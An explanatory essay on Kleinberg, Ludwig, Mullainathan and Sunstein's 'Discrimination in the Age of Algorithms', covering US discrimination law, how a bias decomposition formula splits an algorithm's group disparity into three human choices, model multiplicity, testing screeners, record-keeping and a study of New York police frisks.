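# Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms, by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein

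## Why discrimination by people is hard to prove, and what the two articles claim

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) is an article by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. It concerns decisions such as hiring, lending, college admission and bail, which organisations increasingly make with the help of an algorithm. An algorithm here means a statistical program that learns from past cases to predict how a person will turn out. Critics often describe such programs as black boxes that could hide discrimination. The article accepts that algorithms can discriminate, but argues that a court can establish this more easily for an algorithm than for a person, provided the law makes firms keep and disclose the materials they used to build it.

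Citations date the article to 2018 or 2019 because the *Journal of Legal Analysis* published it online in April 2019, in a volume dated 2018. Kleinberg and colleagues had posted a preprint on 11 February 2019. The same four authors wrote a companion article, *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), which grew out of a colloquium on deep learning that the US National Academy of Sciences held in March 2019. The academy's journal, PNAS, published it online in July 2020 and in its issue of 1 December 2020. Both abstracts make the same central claim, but with different emphasis. In the 2019 abstract, the authors also say that algorithms expose trade-offs among competing values and could become a positive force for equity. In the PNAS abstract, they keep to detection and begin their case for algorithms by conceding that, as people apply them today, algorithms can increase the risk of discrimination.

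### What the law forbids

The 2019 article deals with screening decisions, in which someone chooses people from a pool by using characteristics such as education or past arrests to predict a result they care about, such as job performance or loan repayment. Nobody can be sure which characteristics predict that result best, or how much weight each deserves, so both sides of a lawsuit have plenty to argue about.

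US law recognises two forms of discrimination in such decisions. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. A firm engages in disparate treatment if it rejects a woman for a sales job because she is a woman, whether its managers dislike working with women or its customers prefer to deal with men. If women on average leave the firm sooner than men, preferring male applicants may save money, but this practice, which economists call statistical discrimination, is still disparate treatment.

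Disparate impact means a neutral practice that disproportionately burdens a protected group and lacks adequate justification. The defining case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a pass in intelligence tests for hiring or transfer into certain jobs at its generating plant. Neither requirement was meant to measure whether a person could learn a particular job. Black employees sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on discrimination at work. The Court read the statute to cover practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation", and it called business necessity the touchstone. An employer whose practice has a disproportionate effect must therefore show that it relates to job performance.

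The US Constitution prohibits disparate treatment but not disparate impact. Under its Equal Protection Clause, a plaintiff must show that officials adopted a rule because it would harm a group. Showing that they foresaw the harm is not enough. Some civil rights statutes, including Title VII, prohibit both.

Lawyers disagree about why the statutes should prohibit unjustified disparate impact. Some think that asking for a justification helps expose hidden motives, since a manager who cannot give a good neutral reason may well have had a discriminatory one. Others think the law aims to end the subordination of certain groups, regardless of motive. If the first view is right, disparate impact law is partly a response to the difficulty of proving motive.

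### Why people are hard to question

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate that difficulty with an imaginary trial. A real estate company has hired fewer women than men. A rejected applicant points out that she, like most of the women who applied, has more years of schooling than the men who got jobs. The company answers that it gives more weight to work experience, and the men have more of it. Her lawyers call this a pretext, a reason the company made up after the event. The company has no written rule to check its answer against, because its managers went by their sense of who would be the best worker. The lawyers can call those managers to the stand, but none admits to discriminating. Testimony about sexist conversations in the office does not show what decided the hiring.

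Some managers in that position lie. Others are sincere but mistaken, and here the authors cite psychology experiments. In the 1960s, Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people were less likely to help a stranger when more bystanders were around. The researchers asked the subjects about it afterwards in every way they could think of, but the subjects kept denying that the other people had influenced them. In Ellen Langer's photocopier experiment, a stranger asked to jump the queue to copy five pages. About 60% of people agreed when the stranger gave no reason, 94% when the stranger claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the only reason given was having to make copies. The authors take this as a sign that people respond to familiar situations automatically.

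The bystander experiments are more relevant to a trial because they test whether people can report what influenced them, as a witness must. The photocopier result is weaker support, because the empty reason stopped working when the stranger wanted to copy twenty pages. This suggests that people pay attention when more is at stake, and much more is at stake in hiring someone than in waiting for a photocopier. But the first cut in hiring can be very quick. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* cites an eye-tracking study in which recruiters spent about six seconds on each résumé. It also concedes that the social consequences of unconscious bias remain hard to determine, partly because the people who take the usual tests are not a representative sample. Its argument does not depend on settling that question, because it requires only that people may be wrong about their own reasons even when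 they are honest.

A manager also cannot reliably say what he would have done if the same applicant had been a man. So courts often try to reconstruct the decision from data, but this is hard too. To check whether a firm treated equally productive people alike, someone has to measure productivity, which even for a shop cashier could mean a till that balances, punctuality, total sales or customers who come back. Comparing people with the same qualifications avoids that problem, but then someone has to decide which qualifications count. If a firm has filled ten posts in five years and twenty qualifications are plausibly relevant, almost no pairs of applicants will match on all of them.

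Business necessity raises similar problems. Suppose the head of a security firm requires guards to be able to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which excludes more women than men. He believes guards that fast would catch the suspect in most chases. A judge has little basis for deciding whether he is right.

Statistical tools for detecting discrimination have improved since 2019. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of "unjustified" disparities that flags hiring decisions favouring one group over similarly qualified members of another. It applies to both people and algorithms and does not depend on intent, so an investigator can learn something about disparate impact in human decisions without relying on a manager's account of them. The measure still requires a defensible standard of who counts as similarly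 qualified, and it does not reveal motive, which a claim of disparate treatment depends on.

### What a statistic about a group can prove

The economist Marianne Bertrand and Mullainathan tested for hiring discrimination without relying on the testimony of managers. In a study published in 2004, they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, half with white-sounding names and half with black-sounding names. The résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks for interviews. Because they assigned the names at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap.

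This is strong evidence that employers discriminated, but much weaker evidence about any particular employer. Mullainathan (2019) acknowledged in a newspaper column, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, that bias on average did not show that any one firm was at fault. An average gap of 50% could arise if every employer discriminated somewhat, or if a few discriminated severely and the rest hardly at all.

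Kline and Walters, in *Reasonable Doubt*, distinguish these possibilities using experiments that send several résumés to the same vacancy. In three such datasets, they found little discrimination in most jobs, but the size of the racial or sex gap varied widely from job to job. Their method can detect discrimination by individual employers, so the pessimism about human decisions in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* is somewhat too strong. But an investigator has to send the fictitious applications while the vacancy is open, so a woman who sues over last year's rejection cannot use the method to test how the manager was deciding then.

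*McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) raised the problem under the Constitution. Georgia had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a black man, to death for killing a white police officer. He relied on the Baldus study, a statistical analysis of capital sentencing in the state. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*, the study indicated that race had multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 4.3 in a case like his. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his claim by 5 votes to 4. It held that the Equal Protection Clause required him to prove that the decision-makers in his own case had acted with discriminatory purpose, and he had offered no evidence specific to that case. The Court also objected that his reasoning would extend to every capital case in Georgia with a black defendant and a white victim. Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the opinion, later said this was the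 case in which he most wished he had voted differently.

Statistics can still help prove discrimination in court after *McCleskey*. The encyclopedia article *Capital Punishment and Race* notes that the Court has accepted them as prima facie proof in disputes over jury selection and under Title VII. Prima facie proof stands unless the other side answers it, so an employer can face a serious case built largely on numbers. The employer can answer with a neutral explanation, as the real estate company did, and the question is again whether that explanation is true.

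### The argument

The law professor Anupam Chander had already made part of this reply in *The Racist Algorithm?* (2017), a review of Frank Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society*. "The ultimate black box is the human mind," he wrote. He argued that people can act on prejudices without ever writing them down, whereas programmers must spell out each step and usually document it for colleagues who review the code. He thought this made unconscious bias less likely to enter a program, and deliberate bias riskier for whoever put it there. But he thought algorithms could still discriminate, because a neutral program can learn discrimination from its training data.

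Chander differed from the later articles over what outsiders need to see. He regarded the search for transparency in an algorithm's design as often quixotic, and asked for transparency of inputs and results instead. If the results are systematically discriminatory, he reasoned, that is enough to justify a redesign. Kleinberg and colleagues want more than this, because a court has to decide what caused a disparity before it can say whether anyone broke the law. They agree that reading the code is the wrong way to find out. They propose to examine the choices that went into the algorithm and to experiment with what comes out. Their argument has four premises:

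1. Nobody can reliably question a human decision. People may conceal their reasons or not know them, and they cannot say with confidence how they would have treated a different applicant.
2. Building an algorithm forces explicit choices. Its designers must settle which outcome it will predict, which characteristics it may consider and which past cases it will learn from.
3. Those choices account for any disparity that the algorithm adds to the differences already present between groups.
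4. The law can require firms to record the choices and open them to testing.

Therefore, under such a law, discrimination becomes easier to detect when an algorithm is involved than when people decide alone.

In the conference talk *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, Mullainathan (2019) used his own résumé experiment to contrast people with programs. He did not know what the hiring managers in the study had been trying to achieve, and thought they might not know either. But "You cannot build an algorithm without writing down your label", he said, where the label is the outcome the program predicts. The claim about disparities depends on the more technical point that one program, the trainer, mechanically produces another, the screener, which scores each applicant.

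The conclusion is about evidence of discrimination and leaves open how much discrimination there will be. An algorithm could treat women worse than the managers it replaced did and still leave clearer evidence. Many organisations will also let staff overrule the algorithm. The authors reply that good records would show each override, though they grant that overrides bring back the ambiguity of human judgment.

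The argument also depends on the legal requirement. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without suitable safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Algorithms give people new ways to continue past discrimination or act on their own biases, and if a firm has thrown away its training data, investigators may have little to test. In his December 2019 column, Mullainathan again made the argument conditional on "proper regulation", which he said the United States did not yet have.

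## How an algorithm is built, and where a disparity can come from

Suppose a police department wants an algorithm to help it choose recruits. It needs two programs. The trainer uses records of officers the department hired in the past to produce the screener, which scores each applicant by predicting how that person would do in the job. People tend to call both programs "the algorithm", and Kleinberg and colleagues think this confusion feeds the fear that such a program might do anything.

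The department's analysts begin by putting past cases in something like a spreadsheet, with a row for each officer. Some columns record how the officer performed, and the rest hold information from the officer's application. Next the analysts choose the outcome to predict. If they choose arrests, the department will favour people who are good at making arrests, and may pass over those who would have got on better with the neighbourhood. The analysts then choose the candidate predictors, leaving out any that are badly measured or legally off limits.

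The next step is fitting the model, where people do less than outsiders often suppose. If left-handed and right-handed officers performed equally well, the trainer will give handedness no weight. If officers with college degrees did much better, a degree will probably raise the score. Finally, the analysts check the screener on records they held back, because anyone who tries enough versions on the same data will eventually find one that fits its chance patterns. Netflix kept its test data private for this reason when it ran a public prediction contest. In many other applications, outsiders have to trust that the builder did not look at the test data while developing the model.

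This account fits decisions an organisation makes repeatedly, with a trainer, a screener and a dataset it can store. It fits web search and online advertising poorly, because companies in those fields constantly retrain their systems and may not keep snapshots of them.

### Three human choices

Legal scholars had already described many ways bias gets into such a system. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, warned that an algorithm is only as good as its data, which may reflect the prejudices of earlier decision-makers or the inequalities of society. They added that because hardly anyone intends this kind of discrimination, a plaintiff may struggle to find its source and explain it to a judge. Kleinberg and colleagues build on this account but think the source can be found, because it must lie in one of three choices.

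The choice of outcome can disadvantage a group even when the job looks easy to measure. A data-entry firm could measure how much data each worker enters, but it might instead choose hours at work, arguing that an idle computer is wasted. Women who do more of the child care at home may then score lower, whether or not the managers intended this. Kleinberg and colleagues suspect that the most important inadvertent mistake is to predict a human judgment. An algorithm that predicts whom managers would have hired will reproduce the managers' biases, and predicting performance reviews or customer ratings carries the same risk.

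Bias can also enter through the candidate predictors. An employer may collect rankings of four-year colleges, which white students attend at higher rates, but not of two-year colleges and for-profit universities, which black students attend at higher rates. Collecting too little data can also do harm. If a firm records where applicants went to high school but not how well they did there, its algorithm cannot identify an applicant who excelled at a poor school.

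The remaining choice is the training procedure, which includes the past cases used as training data and the method of fitting the model to them. A builder could fit the model badly on purpose, though another analyst might expose this by re-running the training. A firm could also hire its weakest minority applicants for a while so that the training data show minority workers performing poorly.

A disparity can also arise when an honest builder uses someone else's records. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by competent women and hires women only if they had below-average interviews. The dataset contains no interview results. Among the people he hired, women do worse in the job than men who look the same on paper, so an algorithm trained on those records will underrate women. This is an instance of the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for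 people whom past decision-makers selected. There is no record of how the women he rejected would have performed. A person who studied the same records would probably make the same mistake, so Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the error to the data rather than to how the algorithm was fitted.

### The formula

An appendix to the article expresses the three choices as an equation. Let x be a complete description of an applicant, much longer than any application form. For any quantity v that depends on x, D(v) is the average of v among applicants from the advantaged group minus its average among applicants from the disadvantaged group. In symbols, D(v) = Σ [p(x) − q(x)] v(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the shares of the two groups that fit the description x. The other symbols follow the work of building an algorithm:

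- f(x) is the applicant's true productivity.
- g(x) is the outcome the builder uses to stand for productivity.
- r(x) is the part of the description that the algorithm receives.
- h is the function that should turn r(x) into a prediction of the chosen outcome.
- t is the builder's estimate of h from the training data.

The screener's score is t(r(x)). Writing t∘r for "apply r, then t", the gap in average scores is:

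D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)]

The gap in scores equals the true gap between the groups plus the amounts added by the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs, and training. Kleinberg and colleagues call the true gap, D(f), structural disadvantage.

In an invented example of how the sum works, men in the data-entry firm's applicant pool would be 4 points more productive than women on average. Measuring hours instead of data entered widens the gap to 9 points. The application form contains little information about who will work long hours, so predictions for everyone move towards the average and the gap narrows to 7. Training on records from the manager who hired only women with weak interviews widens it to 10.

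| Stage | Gap in points | Change |
|---|---|---|
| True productivity, D(f) | 4 | |
| Hours at work as the outcome, D(g) | 9 | +5 |
| Limited inputs, D(h∘r) | 7 | −2 |
| Trained screener, D(t∘r) | 10 | +3 |

The final gap is therefore 4 + 5 − 2 + 3 = 10 points. A contribution can be negative, so biases can cancel. If training had lowered the gap by 3 points instead of raising it by 3, the final gap would have matched the true gap of 4. But the firm would still have been predicting the wrong thing, and a woman who typed fast but worked short hours would still have lost out.

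### Can anyone measure the parts?

The equation always holds because D(f), D(g) and D(h∘r) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave D(t∘r) on both sides. This would be true even if g were an unrelated measure, such as the applicant's shoe size. The parts therefore always add up to the total, but a court also needs to know how large each part is.

Of the four gaps in the example, the firm can calculate only the last directly, by running the screener on its applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the designer doesn't have access to f or to the applicant's full description. The gap in hours is uncertain too, because the firm knows the hours of only the people it hired. An expert witness therefore could not show that the choice of outcome added exactly 5 points. She could retrain the algorithm to predict the amount of data entered instead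 of hours, and report how much the gap in scores falls. The court would then know how much the choice mattered compared with that alternative, which may be all it needs.

The size of each part also depends on the order in which the analyst considers the choices. Suppose she restricts the inputs first, while still predicting true productivity, and the gap falls from 4 to 1. Switching the outcome to hours then raises it from 1 to 7. The outcome now accounts for 6 points instead of 5, and the inputs for −3 instead of −2, although the algorithm is the same. A plaintiff's expert attacking the use of hours would prefer this order, and the firm's expert would prefer the other.

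A gap in average scores is also different from a gap in who gets the job. Suppose five men score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five women score 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72. Both groups average 70, so D(t∘r) is zero, but a firm that hires the two highest scorers will hire two men. Disparate impact doctrine focuses on disparities in selection rates, as *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) explains. To use the formula in a disparate impact case, an expert would have to recalculate each stage with selection rates in place of average scores. The terms would still cancel in the same way, but each stage's contribution could be quite different.

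### Is the true gap outside the algorithm's account?

The "structural" disparity, D(f), may itself be the result of discrimination, even though the algorithm's builder did not create it. If segregation sent black applicants to worse schools and they do slightly worse in the job as a result, a perfectly built algorithm will reproduce that disadvantage while all three bias terms in the formula are zero. Barocas and Selbst had warned that where past intentional discrimination has shaped the data, there is "frequently no obvious method" to correct it. They also thought Title VII would appear to permit an algorithm that successfully predicts performance, even if its predictions reflect historic prejudice.

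Kleinberg and colleagues accept that real differences between groups may be a product of discrimination. They point out that the average net worth of black households in the United States is about one-seventh that of white households, and say it would be remarkable if such differences had no effect on children's outcomes. A gap in a dataset may therefore be accurate. Society may want to adjust predictions or decisions to make up for the injustice, but the authors regard this as separate from removing bias that the algorithm's builder has added.

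This is a reasonable answer for detecting discrimination, because a lawsuit needs a defendant and the employer did not run the schools. The distinction also fits *Griggs*, where the Court rejected the diploma requirement because it did not measure ability to do the job. In the formula, such a gap comes from the employer's own choices, even though unequal schooling lay behind it.

The answer is weaker when the employer helped create the true gap. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm whose hostile workplace makes women less productive. If f means productivity in the firm as it is, the effect of the hostility counts as structural disadvantage, and the formula attributes none of it to the firm's choices. If f means productivity in a decent workplace, the same effect counts as bias, because the firm's records understate what women can do. The appendix uses only the term "true productivity",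 so a court would have to choose between these meanings before anyone applied the formula.

### Does the recipe settle the result?

According to Kleinberg and colleagues, once the builder has fixed the outcome, the inputs and the training procedure, the screener "has essentially been determined" and cannot add further bias. This claim is complicated by research on model multiplicity, which occurs when many different models can predict the same outcome about equally well. Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, pointed out that equally accurate models can select members of different groups at different rates.

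Reversing a prediction in a close case reduces accuracy only slightly. Suppose a loan applicant has a 52% chance of repaying. A prediction that she will repay is right 52% of the time, and the opposite prediction is right 48% of the time, so reversing it adds 0.04 errors on average. A lender could reverse 25 such predictions and expect only one more error. If most of the reversals favour the group with the lower approval rate, the gap between the groups narrows.

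*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to find the smallest gap in selection rates possible at each level of accuracy. On two of three standard datasets, German credit and health, the gap could be removed by lowering accuracy less than half a percentage point. The third required slightly more than two points. These figures are a best case, because the method counts any list of yes and no decisions as a model, including lists that no ordinary training method would produce. A model drawn at random from those with nearly equal accuracy was usually far from the fairest.

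Models from ordinary training may differ less. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, simulated the selection of patients for a hospital care programme with room for a quarter of them. Shuffling the order of the training data produced 959 neural networks that performed almost equally well, but they made only 75 different selections. Depending on how the researchers generated the models, between 15% and 30% of qualified patients were not selected by any model. Even in the fairest selections, black patients had on average over 10% more chronic illnesses than white patients, which suggests that black patients had to be sicker to be selected. The researchers attribute this partly to biases in the features and data that all the models shared. To that extent, their result supports Kleinberg and colleagues, since the builder chooses the features and data.

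A study of prisons in Catalonia also found limited disagreement between models. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 models to predict which released prisoners would return to prison. They searched among models of nearly equal accuracy for those with small gaps in error rates between groups, which may have made the models more alike. Two models picked at random agreed on 91% of predictions. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the people, and the disagreements were mostly close to the cut-off. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found much more conflict in an American dataset on violent reoffending, where models within 1% of the best gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of Caucasians.

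Kleinberg and colleagues are still right, in a narrow sense, to call the screener a "mechanical result". The same code, run on the same data with the same random numbers, will normally produce the same screener. But this means counting as part of the training procedure details that few builders would think of as decisions, such as the order of the data. In the data-entry example, a run that differed only in such details might have added 1 point at the training stage instead of 3.

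Black and colleagues warn that choosing models on accuracy alone could mask intentional discrimination. For example, a firm might train a hundred screeners, keep the one that selects the fewest women, and truthfully tell a court that none of the others was more accurate. Choosing among the screeners is also a human decision, and an investigator can trace its effect only if the firm has kept the rejected screeners or what it needs to recreate them.

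## What records would prove, and whether the tests work

A plaintiff can investigate how a firm built its algorithm only if the firm kept the materials. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want firms to store the outcome they chose to predict, the candidate predictors, the training data and the training procedure, and to hand them over with the screener in a lawsuit. A firm could store all of these as part of its daily operations.

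In the imaginary case of the real estate company, the court had no way to check the managers' explanation for hiring fewer women. Now suppose the company had used an algorithm. The applicant's lawyers ask for the trainer, the screener and the dataset. Their expert runs otherwise similar men and women through the screener and finds no difference in treatment. But she also finds that the company had the trainer predict sales in an employee's first year, which disadvantages women. When she retrains the algorithm to predict sales over two years, the disparity disappears, and hiring on that basis would have little effect on total sales. The company would then struggle to show business necessity.

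In a real case, the finding about total sales would be the hardest to establish. The expert would need to know how much the rejected applicants would have sold, but no record of that exists because of the selective labels problem. The gap in scores is easier to establish, because she can calculate it by running both versions of the screener on the applications.

Records could also expose a false reason. Suppose a firm picks punctuality as its outcome to exclude women, then tells the court that it values punctuality most. Years of performance reviews and promotions may show that it rewarded something else.

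### Four ways to test an algorithm

The simplest test is to change one trait and run the screener again. If an application scores higher when the expert changes "female" to "male", the screener is using sex. She can also change a high school dropout's application to show a diploma and see whether he would have got the job. But if the screener never receives the applicant's sex, the expert has nothing to change, and Kleinberg and colleagues warn that the screener may still rely on a proxy.

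Another analyst can check for tampering by retraining the algorithm with the same outcome, inputs and data. If her version is much more accurate, the firm either did poor work or departed from the normal procedure, perhaps by adding hidden code that lowers every woman's score. But she would not catch a firm that deliberately kept the most discriminatory of many equally accurate algorithms.

An expert can also feed the trainer simulated data, such as a dataset in which black applicants are more productive on average than white applicants. If the resulting screener still selects white applicants at far higher rates, she would suspect that someone had hidden something discriminatory in the trainer.

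Finally, she can compare the firm's choices with alternatives by asking how the disparity would change if the algorithm predicted a different outcome, whether other firms in the industry collect the same predictors, and how the training sample differs from the firm's full pool of past applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues think an unusual choice would suggest discrimination but not prove it by itself. A court might ask the firm to justify the choice.

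Unusual choices can be hard to interpret. One firm may be proud that it never asks about criminal records, while a rival is proud of collecting them in detail. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that employers without this information may rely on race instead, so black applicants may not do better at the firm that doesn't ask. Comparing a firm with the rest of its industry also helps little if every firm has bought the same biased tool.

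### Cost and secrecy

These tests require somebody to have stored the trainer, the screener and the dataset. New laws could extend storage requirements to systems that change constantly, such as web search, but Kleinberg and colleagues accept that the cost could be large. A court could also order storage in a particular lawsuit, which they call an unusual and aggressive step. As a precedent for heavy record-keeping, they cite the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis and which required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. The Act shows that legislators will impose such costs when they think the benefits justify them. Kleinberg and colleagues don't estimate what an employer would pay, but they expect that firms could automate storage at reasonable cost.

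Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle. Public agencies often buy algorithms from companies that refuse to reveal how the algorithms work, because disclosure could reduce the value of their intellectual property. The agency making the decisions may therefore never have held the records a plaintiff needs. Once an agency depends on the product, the vendor can also charge high prices for updates. An agency that cannot pay may keep relying on what Koepke and Robinson call "zombie predictions", which come from a model trained on outdated data.

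### Looking for the guilty variable

Even with full records, a plaintiff has to say what caused the disparity. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a disparate impact claim based on statistics fails unless the plaintiff can point to a policy of the defendant's that caused the disparity. When the decision was made with an algorithm, a plaintiff may want to point to a variable, such as the applicant's neighbourhood.

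Gillis and Spiess, in *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), give reasons to doubt that the tests will work. They address the argument that Kleinberg and colleagues make, but not the article itself. They used data on 1990 mortgage applications in the Boston area to simulate borrowers and which of them would default. Race had no direct effect on default in the simulation. They trained an algorithm on 2,000 of these borrowers, with about fifty characteristics each, and used it to predict default for 2,000 others.

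Withholding race from the algorithm left most of the difference in predicted default between white, black and Hispanic borrowers. Also removing the ten variables most correlated with race reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. In a large dataset, many characteristics are each weakly related to race, and together they can carry much of the same information as race itself.

Next, Gillis and Spiess drew ten samples from the same artificial population. They fitted a lasso, a method that keeps some predictors and drops the rest, to each sample. The models kept noticeably different variables, although their predictions for each racial group were similar overall. If a plaintiff found neighbourhood in a lender's model, it might therefore be there only by an accident of sampling. Another sample might have produced a model without it and with much the same disparity.

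Because the defaults are simulated, the sizes of these gaps can't be applied to real lending. But the experiment does show that a list of a model's variables can explain a disparity poorly. This is compatible with the view of Kleinberg and colleagues, who also hold that a variable's presence in a model does not show that it affects the outcome, and who look for the cause in the builder's choices. A plaintiff following them would name the choice of first-year sales as the policy, and would have to persuade the court that this choice counts as one.

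Gillis and Spiess would give more weight to testing outcomes in advance. In their proposed "discrimination stress testing", a regulator would run a lender's pricing rule on a hypothetical population before the lender used it, much as the Federal Reserve tests banks against imagined economic conditions. The regulator would need the rule but not the training data. Lenders would not have to collect information on race, because the test population would already include it. Keeping that population secret would stop lenders from designing rules just to pass the test.

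The result of a stress test depends heavily on the population chosen. In the simulation, the same rule produced similar predictions across racial groups in the more rural parts of the Boston area, but quite different ones in more urban Suffolk County. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, countered an earlier proposal for technical safeguards by arguing that only actual outcomes can reveal whether an algorithm has discriminatory effects. A stress test could stop a bad rule before it harms anyone, but a regulator would still need to check what happened to real borrowers.

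### The same applicant, but a man

Changing one trait at a time assumes that "the same applicant, but a man" describes a definite person. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann has criticised this way of thinking about discrimination in general, and has extended the criticism to machine learning with the philosopher Lily Hu. They object that sex and race are bound up with how society treats a person, so neither can be changed while everything else about the person stays the same.

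A textbook chapter, *Testing discrimination in practice*, uses an experiment by Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman to illustrate the problem. They sent 38 testers to bargain for cars at about 150 dealerships, in pairs that differed by race or sex. Dealers' final offers to black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men. The testers were of similar age and education, wore similar clothes and followed a script, but Ayres and Siegelman did not try to remove differences in accent. If accent is part of how people perceive race, removing those differences would have hidden some of the discrimination they wanted to measure. Making clothes and behaviour uniform may have had the same effect, leading the experiment to underestimate the discrimination black customers face.

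An expert testing a hiring algorithm has to make similar decisions. If she changes an applicant's sex from female to male, she has to decide whether to also change the name of a women's college or remove a career break to look after children. Leaving these details alone tests only whether the screener uses the entry for sex, but changing them means she has to defend her assumptions about what the application would have said if the applicant had been a man.

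*How I Would have been Differently Treated*, which defends counterfactual tests, argues that whether race affected a program's predictions depends on how its data arose. Its example is an imaginary program that wrongly rates black people as risky more often than white people because its sample of arrests is skewed. Race affected the predictions if the sample is skewed because racist policing brought officers into mostly black schools and never into mostly white ones, but not if it is skewed by chance. Rerunning the program would produce the same scores in both cases, so an investigator would have to know how the police collected the data to tell them apart.

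The test is therefore most useful for finding out whether a screener uses race or sex directly. For proxies, the expert also needs a theory of how the proxy became related to the protected trait.

### Asking for a reason instead

In *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), the law professor Thomas Nachbar cites the 2019 article and agrees that human minds are hard to inspect. But he argues that courts have managed without transparency from people because discrimination law instead requires an employer to give a reason and lets the plaintiff attack that reason as a pretext. Nachbar calls this accountability. He adds that even complete access to a program would not reveal its purpose, because a computer cannot answer an open-ended "Why?"

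He would rely on liability to get firms to keep records. If a plaintiff shows a large enough disparity and the firm cannot justify it, the firm loses, so firms have an incentive to keep whatever records they need to explain themselves. He thinks the law needs only one change, which is to stop employers from arguing in their defence that a machine made the decision. Connecticut has since adopted such a rule. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, a state law in effect since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

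Nachbar is right that a training file shows which outcome a firm chose, but not why. Still, a court deciding whether to believe the firm's explanation can check it against the file. The incentive he describes also takes effect only after someone has shown a disparity, and an applicant who knows only about her own rejection cannot show one.

### What 2.2 million police stops show

Suppose customers buy more from white salespeople. A firm trains an algorithm to predict sales without giving it anyone's race, and the algorithm favours white applicants through other characteristics. Kleinberg and colleagues think this can still be disparate treatment. Jung and colleagues disagree. They think that race-blind algorithms cannot treat groups differently in the legally relevant sense, and that disparate impact is the better standard for judging them.

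Kleinberg and colleagues' position is hard to reconcile with their own remark that using a proxy is more obviously relevant to disparate impact than to disparate treatment. Their position is stronger if the builder chose the outcome or the inputs to favour white applicants, but a plaintiff would then need evidence of motive, which she cannot get by running the screener.

Analysts often measure disparate impact by comparing groups after controlling for every recorded characteristic, which can hide part of the disparity. In *Griggs*, controlling for a high school diploma would probably have reduced the racial gap in hiring, even though the diploma requirement was the practice at issue. Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by controlling only for how well the decision would serve its purpose.

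They applied the method to 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York City police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person is armed. Let W = 1 if the person has a weapon, and let X be the information available to the officer. The person's risk is then:

R = Pr(W = 1 | X)

Jung and colleagues estimated this risk using stops from 2008 and 2009, and applied the estimates to 1.2 million stops from the next two years. They then fitted a model in which the probability of a frisk depends only on race and risk:

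Pr(frisk) = β(race) + β(risk) × R

The measure of disparate impact is the difference between two groups' values of β(race). For example, it shows how much more often officers frisked black pedestrians than white pedestrians who were equally likely to have a weapon.

Officers frisked white pedestrians in 44% of stops, black pedestrians in 57% and Hispanic pedestrians in 58%. The gap changes greatly with the method:

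| What the analysis controls for | Gap between white pedestrians and the other two groups, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 to 14 |
| Every recorded characteristic | 3 to 4 |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | about 15 |

Controlling for every recorded variable shrinks the racial gap in frisk rates because officers recorded reasons such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. Controlling for the risk of having a weapon slightly widens the raw gap, because the white pedestrians whom officers stopped were more likely to have a weapon but were frisked less often.

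The risk estimates are uncertain. Officers found weapons in 1.7% of frisks, and nobody knows how many of the people they did not frisk were armed. Officers may also have noticed things they did not record. To see how much missing information could matter, Jung and colleagues removed twenty recorded circumstances of each stop and estimated the risks again. Even if missing information had skewed the original estimates by as much as this removal changed them, the gap would still be at least 7.5 points.

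These stops were human decisions, so they show that people are easier to test for disparate impact than *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* suggests. Disparate treatment by people can also be proved. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal court ruled that the police had carried out the stops with racial animus, in violation of the Equal Protection Clause. But the conditions for proof were unusually good, because officers had to fill in a standard form after every stop and a frisk has a clear purpose that an analyst can check. An employer that has filled ten posts in five years offers no such evidence. And no one can repeat a stop with a pedestrian of another race, or retrain the officers with a different goal and see how the gap changes.

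### Records in practice

By late 2026, American law had adopted parts of what Kleinberg and colleagues proposed. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The requirement covers storage, but a rejected applicant still needs to get access to the data.

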